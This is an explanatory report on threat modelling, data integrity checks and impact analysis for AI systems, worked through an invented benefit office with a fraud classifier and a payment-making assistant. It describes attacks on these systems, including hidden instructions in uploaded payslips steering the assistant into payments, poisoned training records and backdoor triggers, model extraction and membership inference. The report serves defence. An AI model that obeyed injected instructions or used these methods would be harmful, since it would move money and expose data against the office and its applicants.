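# Threat modelling, data integrity verification and impact analysis for AI systems in organisations

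## What are algorithmic risks, and what does each of the three analyses find out?

Algorithmic risk is the chance that an automated system's output or action causes harm or loss, weighted by its severity. The system may be a small statistical model that sorts insurance claims, or a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text) that answers customers and sends them money. When such a system fails, it can harm people who never chose to deal with it, such as a tenant whose benefit stops. It can also harm the organisation that runs it, which may lose money, end up in court or be unable to do its work.

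Organisations study this risk with three kinds of analysis. In threat modelling, analysts work out how someone could deliberately make the system do harm and what the organisation does about it. Data integrity verification checks whether anyone has made unauthorised changes to the data the system learns from or works with. In impact analysis, the organisation establishes whom a failure would hurt, how severely, and what it would cost. Hazard analysis, a practice from safety engineering, complements threat modelling by finding failures that no attacker causes.

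Security teams did much of this for ordinary software long before AI. In that software, a programmer writes the decision rules and a colleague can read them, but a machine-learning model derives its rules from data. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC, 2025) warns, in guidance issued with the US National Security Agency and four other agencies, that an attacker who can manipulate the data can therefore manipulate the system's logic. The data a model learns from needs the protection that organisations normally give to program code.

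### An invented example: the benefit office

A housing-benefit office in an EU country receives 200,000 claims a year and runs two AI systems. One is a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) that flags claims for fraud review. The office retrains it every month on 1,000,000 past claims.

The other system is an assistant built on a purchased language model. It reads the documents that applicants upload, searches the office's rule manuals, and can release emergency payments of up to €500. Because it can make payments, it is an agent, an AI system that acts through tools as well as producing text.

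The two systems carry different risks. The assistant can lose at most €500 in a single payment, but it can make many payments. The classifier moves no money, but it processes about 17,000 claims between retrainings, so a small fault affects many households before anyone replaces the model.

### The basic terms

Risk combines likelihood and impact. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a 2012 handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats risk as a function of the two. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, likewise defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

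A threat is a way someone could deliberately make the system do harm. For example, an applicant might hide an instruction in an uploaded payslip for the assistant to release €500. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm without any attacker. For example, the classifier might flag so many honest claims that reviewers cannot clear them before the rent falls due, and tenants fall into arrears.

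The *STPA Handbook* (2018), Nancy Leveson and John Thomas's manual for one method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard more strictly, as a condition of the whole system over which its designers or operators have some control. At a nuclear power station, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind that carries it towards a town is not, because no engineer controls the wind. A broken component is only a possible cause of a hazard. At the benefit office, a date field that changes format is a cause, eligible claims stuck in review past the rent date are the hazard, and an eviction is the loss. An analyst who lists only broken components will miss cases where the backlog grows even though every component works as specified.

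NIST uses "threat" more broadly, for accidents and natural disasters as well as attacks. But there are two reasons to keep attacks separate. Analysts estimate the likelihood of an attack from the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target, but they estimate the likelihood of an accident mostly from past records. Attackers also respond to defences, unlike accidental faults such as a faulty date field. An adversary who meets a safeguard may wait, pick an easier target or change method, which NIST calls threat shifting.

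The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, sorting the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but the match is only partial. Malicious use in the report mostly means people using AI against others, for instance in scams and cyberattacks, while the benefit office has to worry about people who turn its own AI against it. One office could not assess systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market.

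A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat succeed or an accident do damage. The assistant has one if it cannot reliably tell an applicant's text from the office's own instructions. A gap in management is also a vulnerability, such as having no one at the office responsible for the file of past claims.

Likelihood only has meaning for a stated period, such as the next year. NIST splits it into the chance that an event begins and the chance that it then does harm. The office might guess that fifty applicants a year would try the hidden instruction and that it would work for one in ten of them, resulting in five bad payments. Impact is the size of the harm, whoever suffers it. A theft of €500 is minor for the office, but wrongly withholding a month's rent can be very serious for a tenant.

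A control is a measure that lowers likelihood or impact. The €500 ceiling limits the impact of each bad payment, and requiring a caseworker to approve every payment would lower the likelihood of one. Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are in place. The ceiling does not stop a fraudster from making twenty claims under twenty names, so that possible €10,000 loss is part of the residual risk.

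### The parts that can fail

The model is only one part of a deployed AI system. At the benefit office, six parts of the system can go wrong, either by accident or because someone intended it.

| Part | At the benefit office | A deliberate failure | A failure without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The 1,000,000 past claims | An insider relabels fraudulent claims as honest | Caseworkers recorded old decisions wrongly |
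| Model | The classifier; the purchased language model | Someone swaps the model file for an altered copy | The classifier treats a postcode as a sign of fraud |
| Retrieval store | The rule manuals | Someone edits an income limit | A withdrawn manual stays in the collection |
| Incoming data | New claims and uploaded documents | An applicant hides an instruction in a payslip | A new form sends monthly income where the model expects annual income |
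| Tools | The emergency-payment function | A fraudster steers the assistant into repeated payments | A lost connection leads the assistant to pay twice |
| People who act on the output | Fraud reviewers and caseworkers | An employee clears an accomplice's claim | Reviewers uphold every flag because they have no time to check |

How long the damage lasts depends on where the bad data enters. A false payslip affects one claim, while a false record among the past claims affects the next classifier and, through it, thousands of new claims. Unless someone removes that record, it will still be in the data at the following retraining. The retrieval store is a collection of documents that a language model searches before it answers. The model learns nothing permanent from the manuals in it, but an altered page can lead to wrong answers at every search until someone corrects it.

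Data also moves between these categories, as when this year's incoming claims become next year's training data. ASD's ACSC therefore advises organisations to apply the same security standards to new data and user feedback entering a model as to the original training data, and to revalidate the system each time.

People belong on the list because a flag causes harm only when a reviewer acts on it and withholds the money. Reviewers are a control if they look properly, but a vulnerability if they approve whatever the screen shows, and the organisation chart looks the same either way.

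### Providers, deployers and the training data that buyers cannot see

A provider is the body that builds or sells an AI system, and a deployer is the body that uses it in its own work. Under the European Commission's published definitions, a body that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider even if the system is only for its own use. The benefit office is therefore both provider and deployer of its classifier. The office's role for the assistant depends on who assembled it. If the office's staff connected the purchased model to the manuals and the payment function, the office is a downstream provider, the Act's term for a body that integrates a model into an AI system. If a supplier delivered the assistant complete, the office is only its deployer. In both cases, another company trained the language model.

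The office holds all one million records the classifier was trained on, so it can verify them by counting them, comparing them with the original files and recording who changed what. It can't run these checks for the language model because it has none of the training text.

A buyer will not learn much by asking the developer, either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 possible disclosures. The average was 40 points, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the topics on which the companies disclosed least. The fall may partly reflect changes to the index, which replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, tightened others and added new companies. Those changes are less likely to explain why the average is so low. Buyers do have some choice, since IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and companies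 that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more than the rest.

European law closes only part of this gap. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the related recital, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and the official template lets providers protect business secrets. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search had found five such summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider.

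At that time the EU's AI Office could not yet enforce the duty. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More summaries should follow. But the template covers the kinds and sources of data, such as public datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. Even a perfectly completed summary would not show the benefit office whether someone had planted harmful records in that data.

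The office has to rely on the developer's word about the training data. ASD's ACSC advises buyers to obtain assurances about the data and its sources, to seek formal certification that the training data contained no known compromised material, and to be cautious with any model that comes without such assurances. This certification covers only known compromised material, and the same guidance describes the filtering of web-scale data as a best-effort endeavour, so a developer can sign the certificate honestly and still be wrong. The office should therefore treat the language model as a part it cannot inspect and focus on the parts it controls: the manuals, the uploaded documents and the right to make payments.

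### How the analyses depend on one another

A simple calculation shows where each analysis enters. For one kind of tampering over one year,

expected harm = chance of an attempt × chance that it goes unnoticed × harm if it does.

Threat modelling identifies the attempt and the data it would touch, and gives a rough estimate of the first term. Integrity checks determine the second term, and impact analysis supplies the third.

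Suppose the office puts the chance that someone alters the file of past claims this year at 2%. Without checks, such a change would go unnoticed nine times in ten, and the resulting classifier would wrongly delay 1,000 eligible claims. The expected harm is 0.02 × 0.9 × 1,000, or 18 delayed claims a year. If a check before every retraining cuts the chance of missing the change to one in ten, the figure falls to 2. Someone might be ten times as likely to tamper with the opening hours in the manual, but a wrong opening time costs an applicant a wasted journey, and the office would be foolish to spend the same effort on it. (All these numbers are invented, and real ones would be little better than informed guesses.)

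Multiplying likelihood by impact is also a choice, as NIST prescribes no formula for combining them. Eighteen certain delays and a 1.8% chance of a thousand delays get the same score, yet the office might cope easily with the first and be overwhelmed by the second. NIST also allows an organisation to express risk as several values instead of one. That seems better for the benefit office, because a single total would let money saved on fraud offset harm to tenants.

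The calculation only covers events that somebody has thought of. NIST distinguishes assessments that start with threats, impacts or vulnerabilities. It warns that any single starting point can leave some risks unidentified, and proposes repeating the analysis from a different one. Analysts who start with fraudsters and disgruntled employees will find the hidden instruction and the altered records, but they may never ask what happens when rents rise across the city and honest claims begin to resemble the fraudulent ones of three years ago. Analysts who start with the evicted tenant and work backwards are likely to reach that question quickly. They are also more likely to overlook a €500 trick because it looks trivial, even though the losses add up if someone repeats it two hundred times.

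An error in one analysis passes into the others. If the threat model leaves out the rule manuals, no one will think to check them for changes. If the impact analysis counts only the office's own losses, the file of past claims will seem hardly worth protecting, because a delayed claim costs the office almost nothing. Integrity checks can show only that a record has not changed since the office stored it, not that it was true at the time, so they will not catch a caseworker's honest mistake from four years ago.

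For the same reason, organisations need to repeat these analyses. In the life cycle that ASD's ACSC sets out, threat modelling and a first impact assessment belong to the planning stage, integrity checks begin when the organisation collects its data, and impact assessment is repeated once the system is running. The benefit office would check its past claims twelve times a year, before each retraining. It would revisit the threat model whenever the assistant gained a new tool, and would redo both the threat model and the impact analysis if the payment ceiling rose from €500 to €5,000, even if the AI model had not changed.

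## How is a threat model of an AI system built?

A threat model is a structured description of a system, the threats to it and the response to each. Most current practice follows four questions, whose wording Adam Shostack (2024) explains in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. Analysts first ask "What are we working on?" and describe the system. They then ask "What can go wrong?" and list the threats. Next, they ask "What are we going to do about it?" and decide how to respond to each threat. Finally, they ask "Did we do a good job?" and check the whole exercise.

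Shostack, who led work on one of Microsoft's threat-modelling tools, deliberately leaves the word "threat" out of the second question so that people without security training can take part and nobody argues over definitions. He also prefers "working on" to "building", because a team that asks what it is building tends to reopen every old decision instead of focusing on the parts it is changing now, which it can still fix easily. At the benefit office, a caseworker and someone from payments should take part as well as the developers. *ThreatForest* (2026), which presents a tool for automating threat modelling, puts a typical manual session at 90 to 120 minutes.

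### What are we working on?

A threat model of an AI system is usually built from a data flow diagram, which shows where data enters the system, what handles it and where it is stored. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, describes the diagram's four kinds of element. External entities are people and systems outside the one being modelled, processes are running programs, data stores hold data at rest, and data flows are the arrows between them. Analysts first draw the whole system as one box, then break it into its main parts, which often gives enough detail.

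The benefit office's diagram might have three external entities (applicants, staff and the bank), three processes (the assistant, the classifier and the payment function) and three data stores (current claim files, past claims and rule manuals). Twelve arrows show how data moves between them. One shows an applicant's payslip going to the assistant, and another shows a payment order going from the assistant to the payment function. A less obvious arrow shows decided claims going into the file the classifier learns from.

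A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, and analysts draw it as a line across the arrow. The payslip crosses a boundary when it reaches the assistant. The payment order crosses another, because the payment function can move money and the assistant has just read documents from strangers. Another boundary lies in front of the past claims, because what an applicant types this month may affect next month's classifier.

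Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a guide for development teams, recommends treating every boundary where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default. It also places a boundary inside the assistant, at the step where software combines the office's instructions, the retrieved manual pages and the applicant's documents into one text for the model. A diagram that shows the assistant as one box omits that step. Design documents can also omit inputs that people use in practice. If caseworkers regularly paste landlords' emails into the assistant, the diagram needs an arrow for those emails, even if the original design didn't include them.

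The office cannot diagram the inside of the language model it bought. In a separate paper, Shostack points out that a system's creators have different information, skills and choices from outsiders who analyse it, such as consumers comparing products. A deployer is somewhere in between, since it controls the connections to the model but not the model itself. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) propose that analysts write down what an adversary could have done to such a component before it arrived, and justify the answer from provenance records, the producer's reputation or the amount of independent study the component has received. The office might assume that strangers could have added text to the model's training data but could not have rewritten the finished model. That assumption may be wrong, but because it is written down, a later reader can find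 and challenge it.

The description also has to name the assets, meaning the things worth protecting. In an AI system these include the data a model learns from and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, who work at Intel, identify eight types:

- inputs
- outputs
- details that accompany outputs, such as confidence scores
- datasets
- model parameters, which include the weights
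- hyperparameters, the settings that govern the model's design and training
- the criteria for validating and monitoring the model
- the results of that validation and monitoring

An office could easily overlook the results. A report on which false claims the classifier tends to miss would be very useful to a fraudster, and it may well be in a shared folder.

### What can go wrong?

STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, sorts threats into six categories whose initials form the name.

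| Category | What the attacker does | An instance at the benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as another person or program | A line in an uploaded letter poses as a message from the office's staff |
| Tampering | Changes data or software without authority | An insider relabels fraudulent past claims as honest before the next retraining |
| Repudiation | Denies an action that nobody can prove | The log shows only that "the assistant" paid, so an applicant can deny having asked |
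| Information disclosure | Obtains private information | An applicant gets the assistant to reveal details of someone else's claim |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unavailable | Someone submits thousands of long documents, and honest applicants cannot get through |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights that he or she should not have | An applicant steers the assistant into making a payment |

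Analysts apply the categories to the diagram element by element. In the scheme that Scandariato and colleagues describe, analysts check an external entity for two categories (spoofing and repudiation), a data flow or data store for three (tampering, information disclosure and denial of service), and a process for all six. For the office's diagram, that makes 3 × 2 + 12 × 3 + 3 × 3 + 3 × 6 = 69 combinations. This is a lot for a small system, but most will be uninteresting, and analysts can treat similar arrows as one.

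STRIDE's categories overlap. A letter with a hidden instruction is spoofing when it imitates the staff and elevation of privilege when the payment goes out. The office's choice of label matters little, provided that the threat is on the list. A more serious limitation is that STRIDE has no category for a classifier that wrongly flags honest claims with no attacker involved. Microsoft wants teams to include such accidents in the threat model, and safety engineers have methods designed for them, such as STPA.

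Microsoft's guide also explains why AI systems break two assumptions behind ordinary threat modelling. Conventional software treats outside text as data, but a language model receives instructions and content in one stream and does not reliably keep them apart. A sentence in a payslip can therefore act as a command, which security specialists call prompt injection.

The other assumption is that the same input always gives the same output. Suppose a hidden instruction works once in a hundred attempts. Testers who try it twenty times have an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.99 to the power of 20). They would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. An applicant who is refused can upload the document again, so twenty clean runs should not reassure the office much.

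For each asset, analysts then ask how much control an attacker could gain over it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish nine capabilities: four degrees of reading an asset, four degrees of changing it, and the ability to withhold it. The capability they call "contribute", which means adding data to an asset without being able to read the rest of it, is unusually important for AI. Someone who can only add a record to a database usually can't do much harm in ordinary software, but in an AI system the same access is enough for prompt injection and for some kinds of poisoning (placing harmful records in data that a model learns from or looks up).

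One example is a backdoor, which is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker needs to contribute to the training data and later make a limited change to an input to add the trigger. At the benefit office, every applicant can do both, because this year's claims become training data and anyone can file another claim. The office therefore can't rule out the attack on grounds of access, though one applicant might not be able to add enough records for it to work.

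### Starting from the assets

STRIDE starts from the diagram's elements. An asset-centric method starts from what the organisation most wants to protect, which can shorten the list considerably. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, set out seven steps and built a tool, ThreatFinderAI, to support them:

1. Name the key asset and the property that matters most, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
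2. Draw the system, including stages that a supplier carries out, such as collecting the training data.
3. List the assets in the drawing.
4. Look up known threats to those assets in published catalogues of attacks.
5. Discard the threats that do not apply.
6. Choose controls.
7. Estimate the business risk that remains.

They tried the method at a legal advisory company that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. The company chose the confidentiality of customer data as its goal. It gave less weight to the accuracy of the letters, since an adviser would check each one. The tool found ten assets in the drawing, four of them relevant to confidentiality, and suggested six threats to the customer data. The architect excluded threats that arise during the model's development, which left three. The company set aside one of those, theft from its customer database, because its records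 were already in the cloud and the new system would not change that.

The two remaining threats were that customer data could leak through the prompt and that sensitive or copyrighted material could appear in the letters. The company concluded that it should remove personal details before they reached the model, log inputs and outputs, and review every letter.

Two threats are much easier to discuss than 69 combinations, but the first step largely determined the outcome. If the adviser's check is only a quick glance, wrong letters will reach clients, and this threat model doesn't cover them. An organisation using the method should probably run it more than once, with a different key asset each time. For the benefit office, the key asset might be the emergency fund in one run and the correctness of fraud flags in another.

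### An attack tree for the benefit office

An attack tree takes one bad outcome and works backwards to the ways of causing it. The outcome is the root, and the attacker's individual steps are the leaves. In between are OR nodes, where any one branch is enough, and AND nodes, where the attacker needs every branch. A simple tree for the office looks like this:

- An unentitled payment is released (OR)
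  - The assistant releases an emergency payment (OR)
    - Hidden instruction (AND): an applicant uploads a document with an instruction in it; the assistant follows it
    - Forged evidence (AND): an applicant uploads false proof of an emergency; the assistant accepts it
    - Altered rule (AND): someone gains the right to edit the manuals; that person changes who qualifies; an accomplice applies
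    - Stolen login (AND): someone takes over an entitled applicant's account; that person requests payment to a new bank account
  - The office pays regular benefit on a false claim (AND)
    - The classifier does not flag the claim (OR): an insider has relabelled similar past claims as honest; the applicant imitates an honest claim
    - A caseworker approves the claim
  - An employee with payment rights pays an accomplice

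The tree contains seven routes to the root. The office can block an AND node by stopping any one of its branches, but it has to stop every branch to block an OR node. Controls close to the root therefore tend to block more routes than controls near the leaves.

| Control | Routes it cuts |
|---|---|
| Filter uploads for hidden instructions | Hidden instruction, in part |
| Require two people to approve each edit to the manuals | Altered rule |
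| Check past claims for changes before retraining | Relabelled past claims |
| Confirm every new bank account by post | Stolen login |
| Have a caseworker approve every emergency payment | Hidden instruction, forged evidence, altered rule, stolen login |

A caseworker's approval cuts the most branches because it adds an AND condition at the point where four routes meet. The approval works only if the caseworker has independent information. A caseworker who looks up the rule in the altered manual will approve the payment, and so will one who accepts the forged letter without calling the landlord.

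Analysts can also use the tree to calculate probabilities. At an AND node, they multiply the chances of the steps. The office guessed earlier that hidden instructions would cause five bad payments a year (fifty attempts, of which one in ten works). If caseworkers miss one bad payment in twenty, the figure falls to 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25, or one every four years. At an OR node, if two independent routes have chances p and q, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). For example, routes with yearly chances of 20% and 10% give a combined chance of 28%.

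Multiplying 0.1 by 0.05 assumes that the caseworker's mistake is independent of the assistant's. This assumption fails if caseworkers see only a summary written by the assistant, because the instruction that triggered the payment can also make the assistant write a convincing summary. The approval screen should therefore show the original documents and the claim file.

### What are we going to do about it?

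Shostack lists four responses to a threat: mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. Caseworker approval mitigates the four routes through the assistant. Removing the assistant's payment function would eliminate them, but a family that runs out of money on a Friday evening would then have to wait until Monday. The office could accept the risk that a few forged letters get through, given the €500 ceiling, or transfer part of the loss to an insurer.

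He also separates repair work from threat modelling. The modelling may be finished once the team has found a problem and added it to its task list. Teams that count every repair as part of the exercise come to think of threat modelling as slow and expensive. Sometimes the best result is a decision not to build something. His example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents, which the organisation would have to protect and would never use again.

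Each entry in a threat model needs enough detail for someone to act on it. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* (Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti) suggests that a useful description identifies the design flaw and proposes a remedy, argues why the threat matters, and fits the particular system. "Prompt injection is possible" does none of this. A developer would know where to start if the entry read "An applicant's payslip can trigger a €500 payment because the payment function accepts any order from the assistant".

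Microsoft advises organisations to assume that an AI model will sometimes misunderstand, and to use controls that limit the damage when it does. The assistant should have only the access it needs, and a person should approve actions that the office cannot undo. Teams should also define early what the system must never do. For example, the office might decide that the assistant must never pay into an account that is missing from the claim file. That rule belongs in the code of the payment function, because if it appears only in the assistant's instructions, other text may override it.

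The office also has to decide which threats to deal with first. Microsoft argues against multiplying impact by likelihood, because behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a worldwide service. It would rank threats by impact and use likelihood to choose the kind of response, such as manual review for rare failures and automated controls for frequent ones. The argument from scale is weak for the benefit office, because with one conversation per claim, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about once in five years. A better reason for the office to distrust low likelihoods is that an attacker who finds a trick that works will use it again.

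Severity ratings taken from other sources also need adjusting. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, rates the same kind of attack as more severe when it requires no special privileges than when it requires high ones. Anyone can apply for housing benefit, so the office should expect attacks through uploads to score at the high end.

### Did we do a good job?

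Threat modelling has been used for a long time, but there are fairly few measurements of how well it works. Scandariato and colleagues published an early study of STRIDE in 2015. Over two years, 41 master's students in ten teams analysed a digital publishing system for newspapers. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct (precision), and the team found 36% of the existing threats (recall). In a third year, 16 students analysed a version with some security controls already in place, with a precision of 76% and a recall of 31%.

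Most of the threats the teams reported were correct, but the teams missed about two thirds of the threats that were there. They found 1.8 correct threats an hour, excluding the time spent writing them up. Results varied widely, with one team finding 53 threats and missing 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more.

Recall was low even though the students were using a catalogue that listed the threats they missed. The researchers counted a threat as missed if it was in the catalogue, applied to the system and did not appear in the report. They had the impression that the number of possibilities overwhelmed the teams. Although the participants were students, they had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who had two hours at most, according to the study.

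Changing how a team works through a system diagram may not help much. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared working element by element with working interaction by interaction. According to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), the teams that worked by interaction did better, but the differences in productivity and precision were not statistically significant.

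ThreatFinderAI produced better results in a small test. Four experts first built a threat model of a real healthcare data platform and identified 44 threats. Seven people without cybersecurity knowledge then modelled the same platform with the tool, and the experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist, had found all the relevant threats. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, the seven scored the tool from 45 to 85, with an average of 62.

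The tool's library of 96 threats already contained all 44 of the experts' threats, so the participants had to recognise threats rather than think of them. Von der Assen and colleagues don't report how many irrelevant threats the participants kept. Still, the result suggests that software can help with the problem the students couldn't overcome by showing users the relevant part of a catalogue when they need it.

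### Can a language model draft the threat model?

A language model can work through long checklists without fatigue, which makes it an obvious candidate for threat modelling. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues tested this idea in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026), using two applications deliberately built with security flaws. They gave diagrams and descriptions of the applications to ThreMoLIA, their own tool based on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's conventional Threat Modeling Tool. An expert then checked how many of the 70 known flaws were covered by the threats each tool listed.

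ThreMoLIA covered 65 flaws in its best configuration, and Microsoft's tool covered 39. ThreMoLIA covered all ten flaws in an AI customer-support feature, while Microsoft's tool covered none of them, so an organisation that relies on an older checklist tool may get no warning about the AI part of its system. Repeating the analysis also increased coverage. On the larger application, which had 63 flaws, two runs covered 54 and 52 separately and 58 together.

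These numbers somewhat overstate the tool's performance. The researchers did not count false positives, so a tool could score well simply by listing a large number of threats. They also compared the combined results of two runs with a single run of Microsoft's tool. The test applications may also have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers changed the names to reduce that risk.

Comparisons with human analysts are less favourable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts on two systems that use biometric login. The tools did poorly overall, and worst on the threats that experts had found. Software matched the threats by similarity of wording, so it may have missed some that the tools had described differently. *Extracting Threats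 from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three LLMs on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The LLMs sped up the work and suggested plausible threats beyond the known ones, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of experts' threat models.

Small models do not seem good enough for even a narrow part of threat modelling. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight relatively small open models, in 52 configurations, on assigning STRIDE categories to six threats to 5G networks. Larger models generally did better, but none was reliable enough, and extra training on security or telecommunications texts did not consistently help. Some answers included made-up categories, or explanations that contradicted the label.

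Agreement between language models is weak evidence that their threat lists are good. In *PriMod4AI*, Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026) had two models list privacy threats to a face-recognition login and a self-driving system. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75 for the login and 0.69 for the self-driving system. The study had no expert list to compare the results with, and two models trained on similar text may well miss the same threats.

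None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap to experts may have narrowed. Someone still has to judge the output. In *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack worries that the drafts are both confident and tedious, so readers are persuaded or bored before they check anything. Shostack, who advises a company that sells such tools, also concedes that a machine draft may improve security where the alternative is no threat model, or one by untrained people. ThreatForest, which drafts attack trees from a system's source code, requires a person to validate the result.

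It would be sensible for the benefit office's staff to make their own list first, then run a language model several times on the same diagram and discuss whatever it adds. Staff who start from the model's list are less likely to mention what only they know, such as the shared password for the manuals.

### Stale diagrams and attacks that nobody imagined

A threat model's diagram describes the system as it was when the diagram was drawn, and its checklist contains only attacks somebody has already thought of. These limitations matter more for AI systems, which change often and attract new kinds of attack.

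Organisations can deal with much of the first problem by agreeing in advance which events trigger a review. The benefit office already has two, a new tool and a higher payment ceiling. It should also review the threat model when its supplier updates the language model, when the assistant starts reading a new kind of document, when different people gain the right to edit the manuals, and after any incident. Reviews can be small. A team that asks the four questions when making each change rarely has to redraw the whole system.

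The approach of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues reduces the work of updating the threat model even further by keeping two separate lists, one of what an attacker could do to each asset and one of what each known attack requires. When researchers publish a new attack, the office adds it to the second list and compares it with the assets, without having to analyse the system again.

Attacks that nobody imagined are harder to deal with. Shostack suggests looking at penetration tests (attacks by hired specialists), bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) and incident reports, and asking whether they reveal fewer or less severe problems over time. If a tester gets money out of the assistant by a route that is missing from the tree, the office should add the route and find out why nobody at the meeting thought of it. A year with no reported attacks is harder to interpret, since there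 may have been none or the office may have missed them. Microsoft therefore recommends logging prompts and actions so that staff can trace a payment back to the document that caused it.

Some controls work even against attacks that are not in the threat model. The €500 ceiling and the caseworker's approval apply to every emergency payment the assistant tries to make, including one an attacker obtains by a method unknown to the office. A filter for hidden instructions, by contrast, stops only the attacks its designers anticipated.

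## Which attacks on deployed AI systems should be expected?

Analysts can start from the public catalogues of attacks on AI systems that several organisations maintain. The catalogues overlap heavily, but each sorts attacks differently and suits a different job.

### The main catalogues

The best source of definitions is NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It separates predictive AI, such as the benefit office's fraud classifier, from generative AI, such as the office's assistant. It then sorts attacks by the attacker's goal: making the system unavailable, making it give wrong results, or obtaining private information. For generative AI it adds misuse, which means getting around a model's safeguards to put it to harmful use. It also states what access an attack requires, such as control of the training data or just the ability to send queries,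 so an organisation can rule out attacks that nobody is in a position to carry out. It does not cover conventional hacking or failures without an attacker.

ATLAS, a knowledge base run by the US non-profit MITRE, follows an attack from reconnaissance to the final damage. Its "tactics" are the attacker's intermediate goals, and its "techniques" are ways of reaching them. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month and that a recent round of work added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

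The most useful part of ATLAS for setting priorities is its label for the evidence behind each technique. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used by an attacker in a real incident.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks risks in short lists. OWASP (2026) compared the latest edition of its list for language-model applications with thousands of real incidents. SC Media gives the order:

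1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (an AI system that can do more than its job requires)
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (use that runs up costs or blocks other users)
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which concern document search
10. Improper output handling

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is a separate list for agents. Its entries include hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges and false messages between agents. Ten entries are easy to discuss in a meeting, but neither list covers fraud classifiers.

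The AI Exchange, also from OWASP, does cover classifiers. This guide of more than 200 pages sorts threats by whether they arise during development, through normal use of the model, or through an attack on the running system. Its questions help an organisation select the threats that apply to it. The benefit office could start there, look up definitions in NIST's taxonomy and check the evidence in ATLAS.

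### Attacks on a classifier

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice, as when slight changes to an image of a stop sign make a vision system classify it as a speed limit sign. A benefit fraudster may avoid detection simply by stating a rent just below the level that usually triggers a review.

An attack is easier when the attacker knows more about the model. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate which change would lower the fraud score most, while an outsider has to try different inputs and watch the results. The office's applicants learn only whether a claim was delayed, perhaps weeks later, so they get few useful tries. A caseworker who can enter trial claims and see the score at once can learn much more, so the office should log those trials.

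Model extraction also relies on repeated queries. The attacker records the model's answers and uses them to train a substitute that imitates it, as Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*. A company that sells predictions could lose sales to the copy. A copy of the office's classifier would have little market value, but a fraudster could use it to test false claims without the office seeing the attempts. Limiting the number of queries and omitting exact scores from the answers both slow extraction.

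Other attacks target the people in the training data. In membership inference, the attacker submits a person's details and looks for signs that the model was trained on that record, such as unusually high confidence. At the office, an attacker who got a positive result would learn that the person had claimed housing benefit. Data reconstruction goes further and recovers the contents of records. Property inference reveals facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of claims from one district.

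Language models can also leak training text, and MITRE's *LLM Data Leakage* includes leaks of data from connected sources and other users. For the assistant, the connected claim files are the bigger concern. If it can open every file, an applicant may be able to prompt it to open a neighbour's. The office can prevent this with ordinary access control that lets the assistant open only the logged-in applicant's file.

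### Prompt injection and misuse of tools

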